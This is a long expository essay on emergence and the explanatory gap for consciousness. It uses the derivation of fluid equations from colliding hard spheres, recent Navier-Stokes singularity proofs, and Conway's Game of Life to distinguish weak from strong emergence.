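# Emergence and the explanatory gap: can detailed physical models explain consciousness?

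## Levels of description and what it means to derive one from another

Emergence is the appearance, in a system of many parts, of properties that the parts do not have. A gas exerts a steady pressure though no single molecule does. Rivers flow, cells live and, on most views, some brains are conscious. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the nineteenth century, when John Stuart Mill held that the behaviour of living beings is more than the sum of what their elements do separately. They disagree most sharply about consciousness, where many see an explanatory gap, meaning that they can see no reason why a given physical process should feel like anything. Whether a physical model could close this gap depends largely on what it takes to derive a property of the whole from a description of the parts. A glass of water illustrates most of what such a derivation involves.

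### One glass of water, two descriptions

A glass holding 250 grams of water contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules. One description of the water lists the position and velocity of every molecule at a given moment, along with the forces between them. Another omits the molecules and gives the density, the temperature and, if the water is moving, the speed and direction of the flow at each point. For water at rest, this second description is very short. Density, temperature and an equation of state (a formula that relates pressure to the other two) completely describe the equilibrium state of a liquid, as the physicist Ross McKenzie points out in *Emergence* (2025).

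The list of molecules is a lower-level description, and the account of the liquid is a higher-level one. These terms are relative, since a description of molecules is itself higher-level than one of the nuclei and electrons they consist of. The lowest level is the microphysical facts, which are the complete truth about a system's particles and fields, together with the laws that govern them. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, the philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson (2001) frame these facts in the language of a completed physics, which nobody has yet. They also stipulate that fundamental mental entities, if there are any, do not count as physics. Without that rule, anyone could make consciousness derivable by adding it to the list of fundamental physical entities.

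Coarse-graining leads from the lower description to the higher by using fewer variables, each standing for many detailed states. For the stirred water, one might divide the glass into cubes a thousandth of a millimetre across, each of which still holds some 30 billion molecules. The average velocity of the molecules in a cube gives the flow there, and the spread of their velocities around that average gives the temperature. A vast number of molecular arrangements share the same averages, so nobody can work out the original arrangement from the averages alone.

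Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, likens coarse-graining to lossy data compression and gives a formula for the temperature of N particles of mass m with no overall flow:

T = ⅓ m⟨v²⟩ (1 ± 1/√N)

Here ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed, and the units set Boltzmann's constant to one. The bracket at the end gives the size of the random fluctuations, which is 10 per cent for a hundred particles, about one part in 170,000 for one of the small cubes, and one part in three trillion for the whole glass. For a single molecule, the fluctuation is as large as the quantity itself, so temperature is no longer a useful concept.

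Plenty of ways of averaging are worthless. Someone could number the molecules and average the velocities of all those whose number ends in seven, and the result would be no help in forecasting where the swirl goes next. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give a test that separates useful coarse-grainings from useless ones. Begin with a detailed state of the molecules. Run it forward by one second under the molecular laws, and then average. Now go back and do it in the other order: average first, then run the averages forward under the laws of the liquid. If both routes end at the same higher-level state, the liquid has laws of its own that work without any news from the molecules. Writing Φ for the coarse-graining and E for each level's rule of change, the condition on a detailed state *a* is

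Φ(E_micro(*a*)) = E_macro(Φ(*a*))

The match may be approximate and hold only within a certain range of conditions, but it is still hard to achieve, because discarding information about a system generally ruins prediction. Researchers have not agreed on how to score one coarse-graining against another. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes several current measures and notes that they can rank the same system differently.

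### Four questions behind one word

People may mean any of four things when they call a property emergent, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

The least demanding definition of emergence requires only that the parts lack the property. McKenzie adopts this definition: water is wet but a single water molecule is not, and a piece of gold is shiny but a gold atom is not. Mass and volume are not emergent, because the whole has only the sum of what its parts have. The definition is easy to apply, but nearly everything has emergent properties under it. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, objects that file cabinets and decks of cards would have plenty of them. The definition also doesn't determine whether a property can be derived from the parts, since we can work out the shape of a file cabinet from the shapes and positions of its panels.

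Other writers call a property emergent when it is unexpected. But whether a property is unexpected depends on who is observing it and when. Experimenters found superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, before any theorist predicted it. Theorists later used the measurements to develop the theory that accounts for it in simple metals. That theory made superconductivity less surprising without changing the metals. For reasons like this, Carroll and Parola try to classify emergence without using surprise.

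A property may also be underivable in practice. A physicist who knows the exact arrangement of the atoms in a solid will still find it extremely hard to predict whether the material is a magnet, an insulator or a superconductor, because the prediction takes so much calculation and good approximations are scarce. This difficulty lessens as computers and methods improve.

Most of the philosophical dispute concerns properties that can't be derived even in principle. Philosophers distinguish these from properties that are only difficult to derive by using a thought experiment from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. His *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795, imagines an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that can analyse all these data. To this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would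 know the future as well as the past. Laplace adds that the path of a single molecule of air is as governed by laws as the orbit of a planet, and that the two seem different only because of human ignorance.

Laplace's calculator has unlimited memory and speed and makes no mistakes. A property is derivable in principle if the calculator could work it out from the lower-level facts, even if people could never do the calculation. It is underivable in principle if, after all possible reasoning, the calculator would still need to make an observation or learn a further law.

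For the test to be fair, the calculator must have the relevant concepts, as Chalmers notes in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). A being with no concept of life could list every atom in a kangaroo without ever noting that the animal is alive, but it would lack a concept rather than a fact. Chalmers and Jackson add two pieces of information that the calculator needs, neither of which is specific to minds. It must be told that the list of particles is complete, because otherwise it could not rule out nonphysical things such as angels. It must also be told where we are in the world the list describes, because otherwise it could not tell which planet is ours.

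Carroll and Parola observe that it is difficult to tell whether something is impossible to derive or just hasn't been derived yet. A long record of failed attempts therefore does little to show that a derivation is impossible, and anyone who claims that something is underivable in principle needs a separate argument.

### Weak and strong emergence

The two standard labels, strong and weak emergence, follow these last distinctions. According to Chalmers, a phenomenon is strongly emergent when it arises from the lower level but truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain". It is weakly emergent when those truths are "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain". These definitions, which Chalmers calls first approximations, overlap because a truth that no one could deduce will usually also be unexpected. To avoid this overlap, "weak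 emergence" is usually reserved for higher-level facts that follow from the lower-level facts but are surprising, or can be found only by working through the lower-level facts step by step.

Chalmers illustrates weak emergence with an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. A shared computer starts to slow down badly when about 35 people are using it. This limit results from many small routines competing for memory and processor time, and the number 35 need not appear anywhere in the operating system. A patient engineer could work it out from the code, the hardware and the users' habits.

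Weak emergence requires no addition to physics, but strong emergence would. If the exact distribution of particles and fields, together with all the laws of physics, left some fact open, something else would have to fix that fact. Chalmers concludes that nature would then have to contain further basic laws, which the philosopher C. D. Broad called trans-ordinal laws in the 1920s. Examples of weak emergence support the idea that simple physics can produce unforeseen richness, while one real example of strong emergence would show that physics is incomplete.

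### Deriving facts and deriving laws

If the calculator starts with a complete record of where every molecule in the glass is at every moment, from the first stir until the water comes to rest, it only has to average to find the whirlpool. Chalmers and Jackson describe this step from a microscopic to a macroscopic description, both in the language of physics, as a mere change of scale, and it is hard to see what could block it. If the calculator has only the starting positions and velocities, plus the laws, it must first compute the record.

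Deriving a higher-level law is a larger achievement than either. An equation for the flow of water has to hold in pipes and rivers as well as in this glass. Its derivation must show that, within stated limits, the averages obey the equation from almost any starting state of the molecules, which an accurate computation of one whirlpool does not show.

Chalmers uses the distinction to answer a worry about chemistry. Even if some laws of chemistry do not follow in any obvious way from the laws of physics, anyone who knew the distribution of atoms throughout space and time could plausibly work out the distribution of molecules. The same point weakens a common remark about the limits of physics. Rizi writes that even a complete microscopic theory would leave many of the rules of higher-level systems untouched, and that a theory uniting quantum mechanics and gravity would not immediately explain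 why financial markets crash. This is plausible as a claim about laws and about what people can compute, but it does not follow that a calculator with the full record of every atom on a trading floor would be unable to work out that the numbers on the screens were falling.

Chalmers also raises an intermediate possibility, in which the calculator succeeds with the full record but fails with only the laws and a starting state. If the laws were enough to compute the path of every particle, the calculator could produce the full record and average it. Failure would therefore mean that the known laws do not determine what the particles do in certain complicated arrangements. Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in this, but outside the case of consciousness he knows of no compelling evidence for higher-level facts or laws that cannot be deduced in principle.

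### Supervenience and physicalism

Philosophers often use the term "supervenience" to say that the lower level fixes the higher one without claiming that anybody could derive one from the other. It means that there can be no difference at the higher level without a difference at the lower one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must match the original's pattern of colours and shapes, so the pattern supervenes on the microphysical properties of the canvas, but the painting's price does not because buyers also care who painted it.

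Supervenience is logical if it could not fail under any laws, and natural if it holds by laws of nature. Chalmers illustrates logical supervenience with a kangaroo. Any world with exactly our microphysical facts contains a physically identical kangaroo that moves and functions in the same way and is automatically alive. His example of natural supervenience is one mole (a fixed number of molecules) of an ideal gas, whose pressure p, volume V and temperature T obey pV = KT. In our world, the volume and temperature determine the pressure. But a world with a different constant K involves no contradiction, and there the same volume and temperature would go with a different pressure.

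The gas example works only because it includes so few lower-level facts. The complete microphysical facts, including the laws, fix how hard the molecules strike the walls, and therefore the pressure. Something that supervenes on the *complete* microphysical facts by natural law alone is much harder to find, but Chalmers proposes consciousness. If he is right, two physically identical people in our world will always have the same experiences, but only because of psychophysical laws, which link physical states to conscious states and which another world might lack.

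Physicalism denies this, holding that everything is physical or fixed with necessity by the physical, so that all higher-level facts supervene logically on the microphysical ones. Chalmers illustrates the disagreement with an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose God has created all the particles and laid down the laws of physics. On the physicalist view, that is enough for there to be kangaroos, prices and pains, but if consciousness supervenes only naturally, God must still add a law connecting it to the physical facts.

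Philosophers disagree about whether logical supervenience guarantees derivability. Chalmers thinks that where it holds, Laplace's calculator could derive the higher-level facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, supervenience can hold with logical necessity even if no one can know this by reasoning alone. The disagreement also affects what counts as weak or strong emergence. The encyclopedia's entry *Emergent Properties* calls emergence weak if it is compatible with physicalism and strong if it is not. A philosopher who thinks that brain states necessitate experiences, but that no reasoning could lead from one to the other, believes in strong emergence by Chalmers's wording and weak emergence by the encyclopedia's. Chalmers's wording is more useful for questions about derivation because it leaves open whether physicalism is true.

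### Phenomenal consciousness

When someone sips from the glass, the water feels cold on her tongue, and there is something it is like for her to feel it. Phenomenal consciousness means that there is something it is like to be a system or to be in a state.

In everyday speech, "conscious" can also mean awake or attentive. But dreamers have experiences while asleep, and the edges of the visual field look some way to a reader who is attending only to the words in the middle. An experience also doesn't depend on the ability to report it, since an infant who cannot yet talk presumably feels the cold water too.

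Chalmers (1995), in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, counts wakefulness, attention and report among what he calls the easy problems. He calls them easy because the ordinary methods of cognitive science suit them, not because they are simple. To explain attention, for example, is to find the process that concentrates a person's mental resources on one part of the available information. Chalmers thinks explanations of this type would leave the felt cold unexplained. Daniel Dennett, who proposed a detailed cognitive model as an explanation of consciousness, did not accept that anything was left over. The definition is compatible with both views, since a person can agree that cold water feels like something and still expect physics to account for it.

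Which properties of a complex system could Laplace's calculator derive from the microphysical facts? Could it derive the cold that the drinker feels, as it could the temperature of the water? If not, would more physical detail help, or is something else missing?

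## A successful derivation: from colliding molecules to the laws of fluids

Laplace's calculator would have little trouble with the pressure of a gas, and neither did the physicists of the nineteenth century. Picture a cubic box of side L that holds N molecules of mass m. A molecule that approaches the right-hand wall at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, which transfers a momentum of 2mvₓ to the wall. It crosses the box and returns after a time of 2L/vₓ, so its average push on the wall is 2mvₓ divided by 2L/vₓ, or mvₓ²/L. Adding up the pushes of all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure. If the molecules favour no direction, the average of vₓ² is a third of the average squared speed ⟨v²⟩, and the pressure p in a volume V satisfies

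pV = ⅓ N m⟨v²⟩

The molecules also hit each other on the way, but in a gas that has settled down these collisions leave the averages alone.

Experimenters had already found that the pressure of a thin gas, multiplied by its volume, rises in proportion to its absolute temperature. In modern notation pV = NkT, where Boltzmann's constant k is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The two equations agree if

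½ m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2) kT

so the temperature of a gas measures the average kinetic energy with which its molecules fly about. A nitrogen molecule has a mass of 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a very warm room, its typical speed √(3kT/m) is the square root of about 267,000, or 517 metres per second. Sound crosses nitrogen at about 350 metres per second at that temperature, which makes sense, since moving molecules carry the sound and it cannot outrun them.

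### Bridge principles

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), took this case as his model of how one theory reduces to another. He thought that in a reduction, the laws of the higher-level theory must follow logically from those of the lower-level one. But the word "temperature" does not occur in Newton's mechanics, so no law about temperature can be deduced from mechanics alone. The deduction needs a further premise, called a bridge principle, that links a term of the higher-level theory to terms of the lower-level one. For the gas, this is the equation relating temperature to average kinetic energy. With that premise, the gas law follows from the formula for molecular impacts. Pressure hardly needs a bridge principle, because it is force per unit of area in both theories.

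The bridge between temperature and average kinetic energy rests on more than a correlation, because mechanics shows that average kinetic energy does what temperature does in a gas. When two gases mix, collisions pass energy, on average, from the more energetic molecules to the less energetic until the averages match, just as a hot body and a cold one come to a common temperature. Faster molecules also push harder on the walls, just as a sealed gas presses harder when heated. It is hard to see what else there is to ask. If physicists had only noticed that temperature and molecular energy rise and fall together, the reduction would rest on an unexplained correlation, and a critic could say that the gap between the two theories had moved into the premises. Whether anything similar could be shown for pain is much more controversial. The bridge does not extend to everything that has a temperature;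 for example, empty space filled with radiation has a temperature but contains no molecules.

### From Newton's laws to Boltzmann's equation

The gas law describes a gas at rest. Deriving the motion of a fluid is far harder, and the mathematician David Hilbert included the task in his 1900 list of open problems. He asked for the mathematics of the limits that "lead from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua". In *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) supply this mathematics for thin gases, by way of an equation that Ludwig Boltzmann introduced in 1872.

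The derivation starts with N identical hard spheres of diameter ε in a box of side 1, in d = 2 or 3 dimensions. The box has no walls, and a sphere that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. The spheres obey Newton's laws. Between collisions, each sphere moves in a straight line at constant speed. When two spheres collide, they exchange the parts of their velocities that lie along the line between their centres, which conserves momentum and energy.

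The number of spheres then grows without bound while their diameter shrinks to zero, and the relative pace matters. A sphere that crosses the box sweeps out a tube with a cross-section of about εᵈ⁻¹, and so it runs into roughly Nεᵈ⁻¹ others on the way. The mathematician Harold Grad worked out that this number, the collision rate α, has to stay fixed:

Nεᵈ⁻¹ = α

The Boltzmann-Grad limit shrinks the spheres' diameter ε and increases their number N while keeping α = Nεᵈ⁻¹ fixed, where d is the number of dimensions, because the spheres would stop colliding if α fell to zero. In three dimensions, halving the diameter therefore means quadrupling the number of spheres. The gas still becomes ever thinner, because the fraction of the box that the spheres fill, about Nεᵈ = αε, shrinks to zero.

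Deng and colleagues prove that in this limit the gas obeys Boltzmann's equation. Its unknown is n(t, x, v), the density at time t of spheres that are near the place x and have a velocity near v:

(∂ₜ + v·∇ₓ) n = α ∫∫ ((v − v₁)·ω)₊ (n′n₁′ − n n₁) dω dv₁

The left side describes spheres drifting in straight lines. The right side adds up the collisions between spheres with velocities v and v₁, over every v₁ and every direction ω of the line between their centres. The term n n₁ counts collisions that knock a sphere out of velocity v, and n′n₁′ counts those that give a sphere that velocity.

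Multiplying two densities gives the right number of encounters only if the two spheres are independent of each other. Boltzmann assumed this, and physicists call the assumption molecular chaos. Deng and colleagues assume independence only at the start (apart from the ban on overlapping spheres) and prove that it lasts. For any group of up to |log ε| spheres, the joint distribution differs from the product of the spheres' individual distributions by a total of at most εᶿ, where θ is a fixed positive number.

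Oscar Lanford derived Boltzmann's equation in 1975, but only for very short times, less than the average time between collisions. Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, a tribute for Yu Deng's 2026 Fields Medal, explains why longer times were difficult. When two spheres that have already collided meet again, they are no longer independent, because the velocity of each reflects the earlier collision. These repeat meetings hardly matter over short times, but over long times the number of possible collision patterns grows enormously, and any of them might destroy the spheres' independence.

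Mathematicians needed a result that holds for longer times, because a fluid flows as it does only after its molecules have collided many times. A molecule in ordinary air collides about seven billion times a second, so a result like Lanford's, which holds only for short times, would cover less than a billionth of a second of wind.

To get past this, Deng and colleagues draw each possible history of collisions as a diagram, cut the diagram into small pieces and bound the probability of each piece. Two spheres can hit each other twice in a row only if one leaves the box, re-enters on the other side and hits the other again. Their relative velocity must therefore point almost exactly from the box towards one of its repeated copies, and only a fraction of velocities of order εᵈ⁻¹ does so. An earlier paper by the same three mathematicians dealt with infinite space, where the spheres eventually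 fly apart and a given number of them can collide only a limited number of times. There is no such limit in the box, and most of the new work is showing that histories with very many collisions among a few spheres are too improbable to matter.

### From Boltzmann's equation to the flow of a fluid

Boltzmann's equation still keeps track of every velocity at every place, which is far more than anyone needs to describe a wind. A second limit removes most of this information. The collision rate α now grows without bound, so that the distance a sphere flies between collisions shrinks to zero. Incessant collisions drive the velocities at each place towards a bell-shaped distribution, the Maxwellian:

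n ≈ ρ (2πT)^(−d/2) exp(−|v − u|²/2T)

This depends only on the density ρ, the average velocity u and the temperature T. Collisions redistribute momentum and energy among the spheres but don't change the total of either or the number of spheres, so ρ, u and T remain when all other details of the velocities are lost. In three dimensions, these are five numbers at each point.

Deng and colleagues prove that the five numbers obey the compressible Euler equations, which express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in a frictionless fluid. The pressure in these equations is p = ρT, the gas law again, in units where k and m equal one.

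Friction comes in when the gas is close to uniform and at rest, and one follows it for longer. For departures from equilibrium of size 1/α, over times proportional to α, the theorem yields the incompressible Navier-Stokes-Fourier equations. For the velocity they read

∂ₜu + u·∇u − μ₁Δu = −∇p,  ∇·u = 0

The terms ∂ₜu + u·∇u give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it travels, and −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that fluid enters any region as fast as it leaves. The term μ₁Δu describes viscosity, which evens out the speeds of neighbouring layers as spheres from a faster layer move into a slower one and bring their momentum with them. The constant μ₁ also follows from the collisions, so nobody has to measure it separately. A companion equation, named after Joseph Fourier, describes how heat spreads.

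Other mathematicians had already worked out this second limit, but they lacked a version of the first that held for long enough to connect with it.

After the spheres have moved for a while, one could calculate their average velocity in some region from a list of their positions and velocities. The final result is that, as the limits are taken, the probability that this average differs noticeably from the solution of the fluid equations goes to zero. In the limit, this coarse-graining therefore passes Carroll and Parola's test.

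### What the derivation needs besides Newton's laws

Deriving the fluid equations from Newton's laws also requires an assumption about how the spheres start out. If half the spheres fly east and half fly west, in parallel lanes that never touch, no sphere ever hits another. The velocities then never spread into a bell curve, and the gas never behaves like a fluid, although every sphere obeys Newton's laws. Deng and colleagues therefore choose each sphere's starting position and velocity at random, independently of the others, from the same smooth distribution. The lanes remain possible but are extremely unlikely, so the conclusion is also probabilistic and holds for all but a vanishing share of the starting arrangements.

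The derivation also requires taking the number of spheres to infinity and their size to zero. The fluid equations hold exactly only in that limit, because the averages in any finite gas fluctuate a little. Like any coarse-graining, the derivation discards the individual trajectories.

I don't think the random start amounts to an extra law of the kind strong emergence would require, if "extra law" means a law about fluids.

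The random start is a condition on positions and velocities, so Laplace's calculator, which has the actual values, could check whether a particular gas meets it. The calculator could also predict what that gas will do without using probabilities, which are needed only for a general law that covers nearly every gas with the same averages. None of the derivation's premises refer to flow or viscosity.

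### An irreversible law from reversible collisions

A swirl in a glass of water dies away, and nobody has seen still water start to swirl by itself. Boltzmann's equation is also one-way. According to his H-theorem, the entropy of the gas, roughly a measure of its disorder, never falls. But Newton's laws work equally well forward and backward in time. If the velocity of every sphere were reversed at some instant, the spheres would retrace their paths exactly. The claim that a one-way equation follows from two-way laws was quite controversial, Kenig recalls.

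A gas starts in the left half of the box and spreads until it fills the whole box. If someone then reverses all the velocities, the spheres must return to the left half. Boltzmann's equation wrongly predicts that the reversed gas will stay spread out, so a correct theorem has to exclude this case.

The exclusion comes from the assumption of independence. Once the gas has spread, almost all pairs of spheres are effectively independent, and the main exceptions are pairs that have recently collided. While time runs forward, these pairs are flying apart, and their shared past hardly ever matters again. Reversing the velocities sends the spheres in each pair back towards each other, so their shared past now determines what happens next. These pairs are too rare to make a visible difference to the density n, but their collisions return the whole gas to where it came from. A description that uses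 n alone therefore leaves out the information needed to predict the return.

It also matters that the independence comes at the beginning. If the spheres ran backwards in time from the same random arrangement, entropy would rise towards the past as well. The direction of time in Boltzmann's equation therefore comes entirely from the starting condition, not from the collisions. Why real gases start out in such states is a separate question, which physicists usually answer by pointing to the very low entropy of the early universe.

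Lanford's theorem already provided this reconciliation, but only over a time too short for much entropy to build up. Near equilibrium, solutions of Boltzmann's equation last forever. Deng and colleagues prove a theorem that holds for as long as the solution exists, and they suggest that it can be seen as justifying the step from reversible to irreversible laws in that setting.

### How close the theorem comes to real gases and liquids

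For gases far from equilibrium, the theorem holds only for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution. It also takes its limits in a set order, first shrinking the spheres at a fixed collision rate and then raising the rate. The two can go together only if the rate rises extremely slowly. The condition is

max(1, α) · max(1, A) · max(1, t) ≪ (log|log ε|)^(1/2)

where t is the length of time that the theorem covers and A limits how densely the spheres can crowd together in position and velocity.

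Suppose the diameter of a sphere is one ten-billionth of the width of the box. Then |log ε| is 23.0, the logarithm of that is 3.14, and the square root is about 1.8. Each factor on the left is at least 1, so their product can be only slightly below this limit. Nitrogen molecules have this ratio to a box nearly four metres wide, in which α is about 12 million at atmospheric pressure. Enlarging the box would barely raise the limit, because the double logarithm grows so slowly. The right side would reach 3 only if the diameter were 10⁻³⁵¹⁹ of the width of the box. By comparison, an atom is about 10⁻³⁷ of the width of the observable universe.

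No real gas comes close to meeting the condition, and Deng and colleagues say that improving it seems hard with their methods. But the condition marks the limit of what the proof can control, and air still obeys the fluid equations beyond it. Engineers use the equations very successfully to calculate the airflow over a jet's wings, as Kovac points out in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* The theorem establishes that collisions and statistics are enough to derive the fluid equations in an ideal limit, but we rely on measurement to show that the limit is a good guide to the air in a room.

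*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (Gao, 2025) accepts that the derivation is mathematically rigorous but denies that it solves Hilbert's problem. Gao's main objection is that the spheres' share of the box, Nεᵈ, goes to zero. That share is about a thousandth in air and close to one in water. Raising the collision rate in an ever thinner gas never produces a liquid, whose molecules are packed together and attract one another. Gao concludes that the derived equations describe a rescaled gas. This is correct for water, and the glass of water with its swirl still has no derivation of this kind.

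Gao also argues that the derivation undermines itself, since molecular chaos fails in a dense fluid, where neighbours collide repeatedly. This objection is weaker than the first, because the gas stays thin within the theorem's limits, and Gao agrees that chaos holds in thin gases. Deng and colleagues also prove that chaos persists there instead of assuming it. Dense fluids still need a different proof. Kenig describes a more ambitious programme that would derive the fluid equations directly from particles, without Boltzmann's equation, but so far mathematicians have made progress on it only by adding assumptions such as artificial random forces.

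The lack of a proof for water is poor evidence that its flow can't be derived in principle. Mathematicians know that the obstacle is the correlations that repeated collisions build up, and nothing about this difficulty suggests a missing law. Fluids made of very different molecules obey equations of the same form, which also weakens the case that the flow can't be derived.

### Where the fluid equations break down

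A derived law can fail where the laws beneath it do not, and the Navier-Stokes equations now provide a proven example. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a proof, produced by an unreleased model, that solutions to these equations can develop a singularity, a point at which the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time. The paper proves that for every positive viscosity, some smooth external force, confined to a bounded region and a limited period, sets a three-dimensional incompressible fluid moving from rest so that its speed becomes unbounded as time approaches 1. The flow is smooth at every earlier moment, and its total kinetic energy stays bounded throughout.

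The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and shoots out along its axis, growing thinner and faster as it shrinks. Any flow satisfies the equations if the force is chosen afterwards to equal whatever is left over. If the flow's speed goes to infinity, that force normally does too. OpenAI's model had to arrange the flow so that the enormous terms in the equations cancel and leave a force that stays smooth to the end. It did this by adding small oscillating pulses around the edge of the vortex, which carry momentum to where it is needed to balance the equations.

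The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution, and its official statement of the problem includes an option that allows such a force. Many specialists were still disappointed. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most groups had been looking for a singularity that the fluid produces on its own, and that three mathematicians had quickly shown that OpenAI's method cannot work without a contrived force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the most important problem was still unsolved.

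The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster solved this problem two months later, in November 2026. With heavy use of AI, they proved that a singularity can form with no external force. As Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they numerically built an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Like OpenAI's proof, theirs comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The unforced result is more relevant here because the fluid equations that Deng and colleagues derive contain no external force.

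At a singularity, the equations give the fluid an infinite speed, which no molecule can reach. Hard spheres conserve energy when they collide, so even a sphere that collected all the energy in the box would have a finite speed. The equations allow an infinite speed because they treat the fluid as continuous, and a continuous fluid can concentrate a finite energy in an arbitrarily small volume. In OpenAI's vortex, each time the time left before the singularity falls to a hundredth of its value, the radius of the core falls to a tenth and its speed rises slightly more than tenfold. The energy of the core still drops to about a tenth, because the core contains so much less fluid. In a real fluid, the shrinking core would run out of molecules before its speed could become infinite.

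To estimate roughly when this happens, suppose that the speed of the core times its radius equals the viscosity, which for water is about a millionth of a square metre per second. A core with a radius of one nanometre, or three or four water molecules, would then be spinning at a kilometre per second. An average over so few molecules means very little, and the assumption that water keeps a constant density would have failed at somewhat lower speeds.

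The derivation's assumptions make this failure predictable. Deng and colleagues start from a smooth solution of the fluid equations and show that the spheres follow it. Their second limit also requires the distance between collisions to be tiny compared with any feature of the flow, which eventually stops being true in a shrinking vortex. The applied mathematician Florian Schaefer, whom Kovac interviewed, makes the same point about engineering, where the equations are treated as an approximation with a "regime of validity".

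Nagel's picture of reduction is therefore too strict. The mechanics of molecules implies only that the averages nearly obey the Navier-Stokes equations under certain conditions, which also follow from the mechanics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that where these conditions fail, one would have to track each particle individually. That is hopeless for people, but Laplace's calculator would already be doing it, and could follow the molecules through the moment at which the fluid equations give no answer.

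## Weak emergence: consequences that can be found only by calculation, or not at all

We can predict the wind without tracking every air molecule, because the fluid equations give the same answer with far less calculation. Other systems seem to have no such shortcut, even when their laws fit into two sentences. The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. Someone chooses a starting pattern, and the rules determine everything after that.

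### How a glider moves

Life takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At each step, all the cells are updated at the same time. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise stays dead.

The diagram follows five living cells, a pattern known as the glider, through four steps:

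```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the cell at the top and the left-hand cell in the row of three die, because each has only one living neighbour. The other three cells have two or three living neighbours and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three living neighbours and come to life, one directly above the left end of the row and one directly below its middle. In each later step, two cells die and two come to life. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right.

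A glider is a pattern that travels across the grid while the cells stay in place. If nothing gets in its way, it moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after four million steps it will be a million cells further down and a million further to the right. This law of the pattern passes Carroll and Parola's test for a useful coarse-graining, since it predicts the glider's position without any information about single cells.

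### Unexpected, or derivable only by simulation

Chalmers treats the glider as a clear case of weak emergence without strong emergence. Few people who read the rules would expect it, but anyone can deduce it by applying them. People's expectations vary, and Chalmers accepts that this makes emergence "a psychological property". Under a sharper definition, emergence occurs when simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce complex and interesting behaviour. That excludes a long accounting program, because its programmers put the complexity in themselves, but people also disagree about what is interesting.

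In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) defines weak emergence without mentioning observers. His definition applies to a system S whose parts change according to a rule D, the microdynamic. A macrostate P is a state of the whole that consists of states of its parts. P is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from D and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying D repeatedly and checking whether P has occurred. If the system is closed and has no chance events, its only external condition is its starting state. Otherwise, the external conditions also include whatever enters from outside and the outcome of every chance event.

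Bedau's main example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five living cells:

```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

The R pentomino soon grows into a large, disorderly crowd of cells that throws off gliders. Some patterns grow forever, such as the glider gun, which fires a new glider at regular intervals. The R pentomino settles down after 1,103 steps, and apart from the escaped gliders, what remains fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out that its growth ends is to run it, so Bedau counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent.

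The two definitions disagree about the glider. Newcomers to Life don't expect it, so it is weakly emergent for Chalmers. But anyone who has followed a lone glider for four steps can calculate its position at any later time with a single division, so that position is not weakly emergent under Bedau's definition. Other outcomes are weakly emergent for Bedau but not for Chalmers. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau describes a variant of Life in which a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive. Starting patterns quickly collapse into a few still or blinking remnants. After a few trials, nobody finds this surprising, but one still has to run the simulation to learn exactly which remnants a given pattern will leave.

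Bedau's definition is more useful for questions about derivation, though many things satisfy it. He accepts that a knife's ability to slice bread might be weakly emergent from its molecules, and that most weakly emergent states are of no interest. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the macrostates must be underivable without simulation and also algorithmically compressible, which means that some description of them is shorter than a full list. A glider gun's regular output is compressible, unlike a random jumble of cells.

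### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no computation essentially simpler than the process itself can determine its outcome. To see what a simpler computation would be, take another of Bedau's variants, in which a dead cell comes to life if it has at least one living neighbour and no cell ever dies. A single living cell then grows into a square, and after t steps the number of living cells is

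(2t + 1)²

We can calculate that there are 4,004,001 living cells after a thousand steps without working through the first 999. No formula of this sort is known for the R pentomino. To learn its state at step 1,103, we work through the 1,102 steps before it, and looking twice as far ahead takes about twice as many steps.

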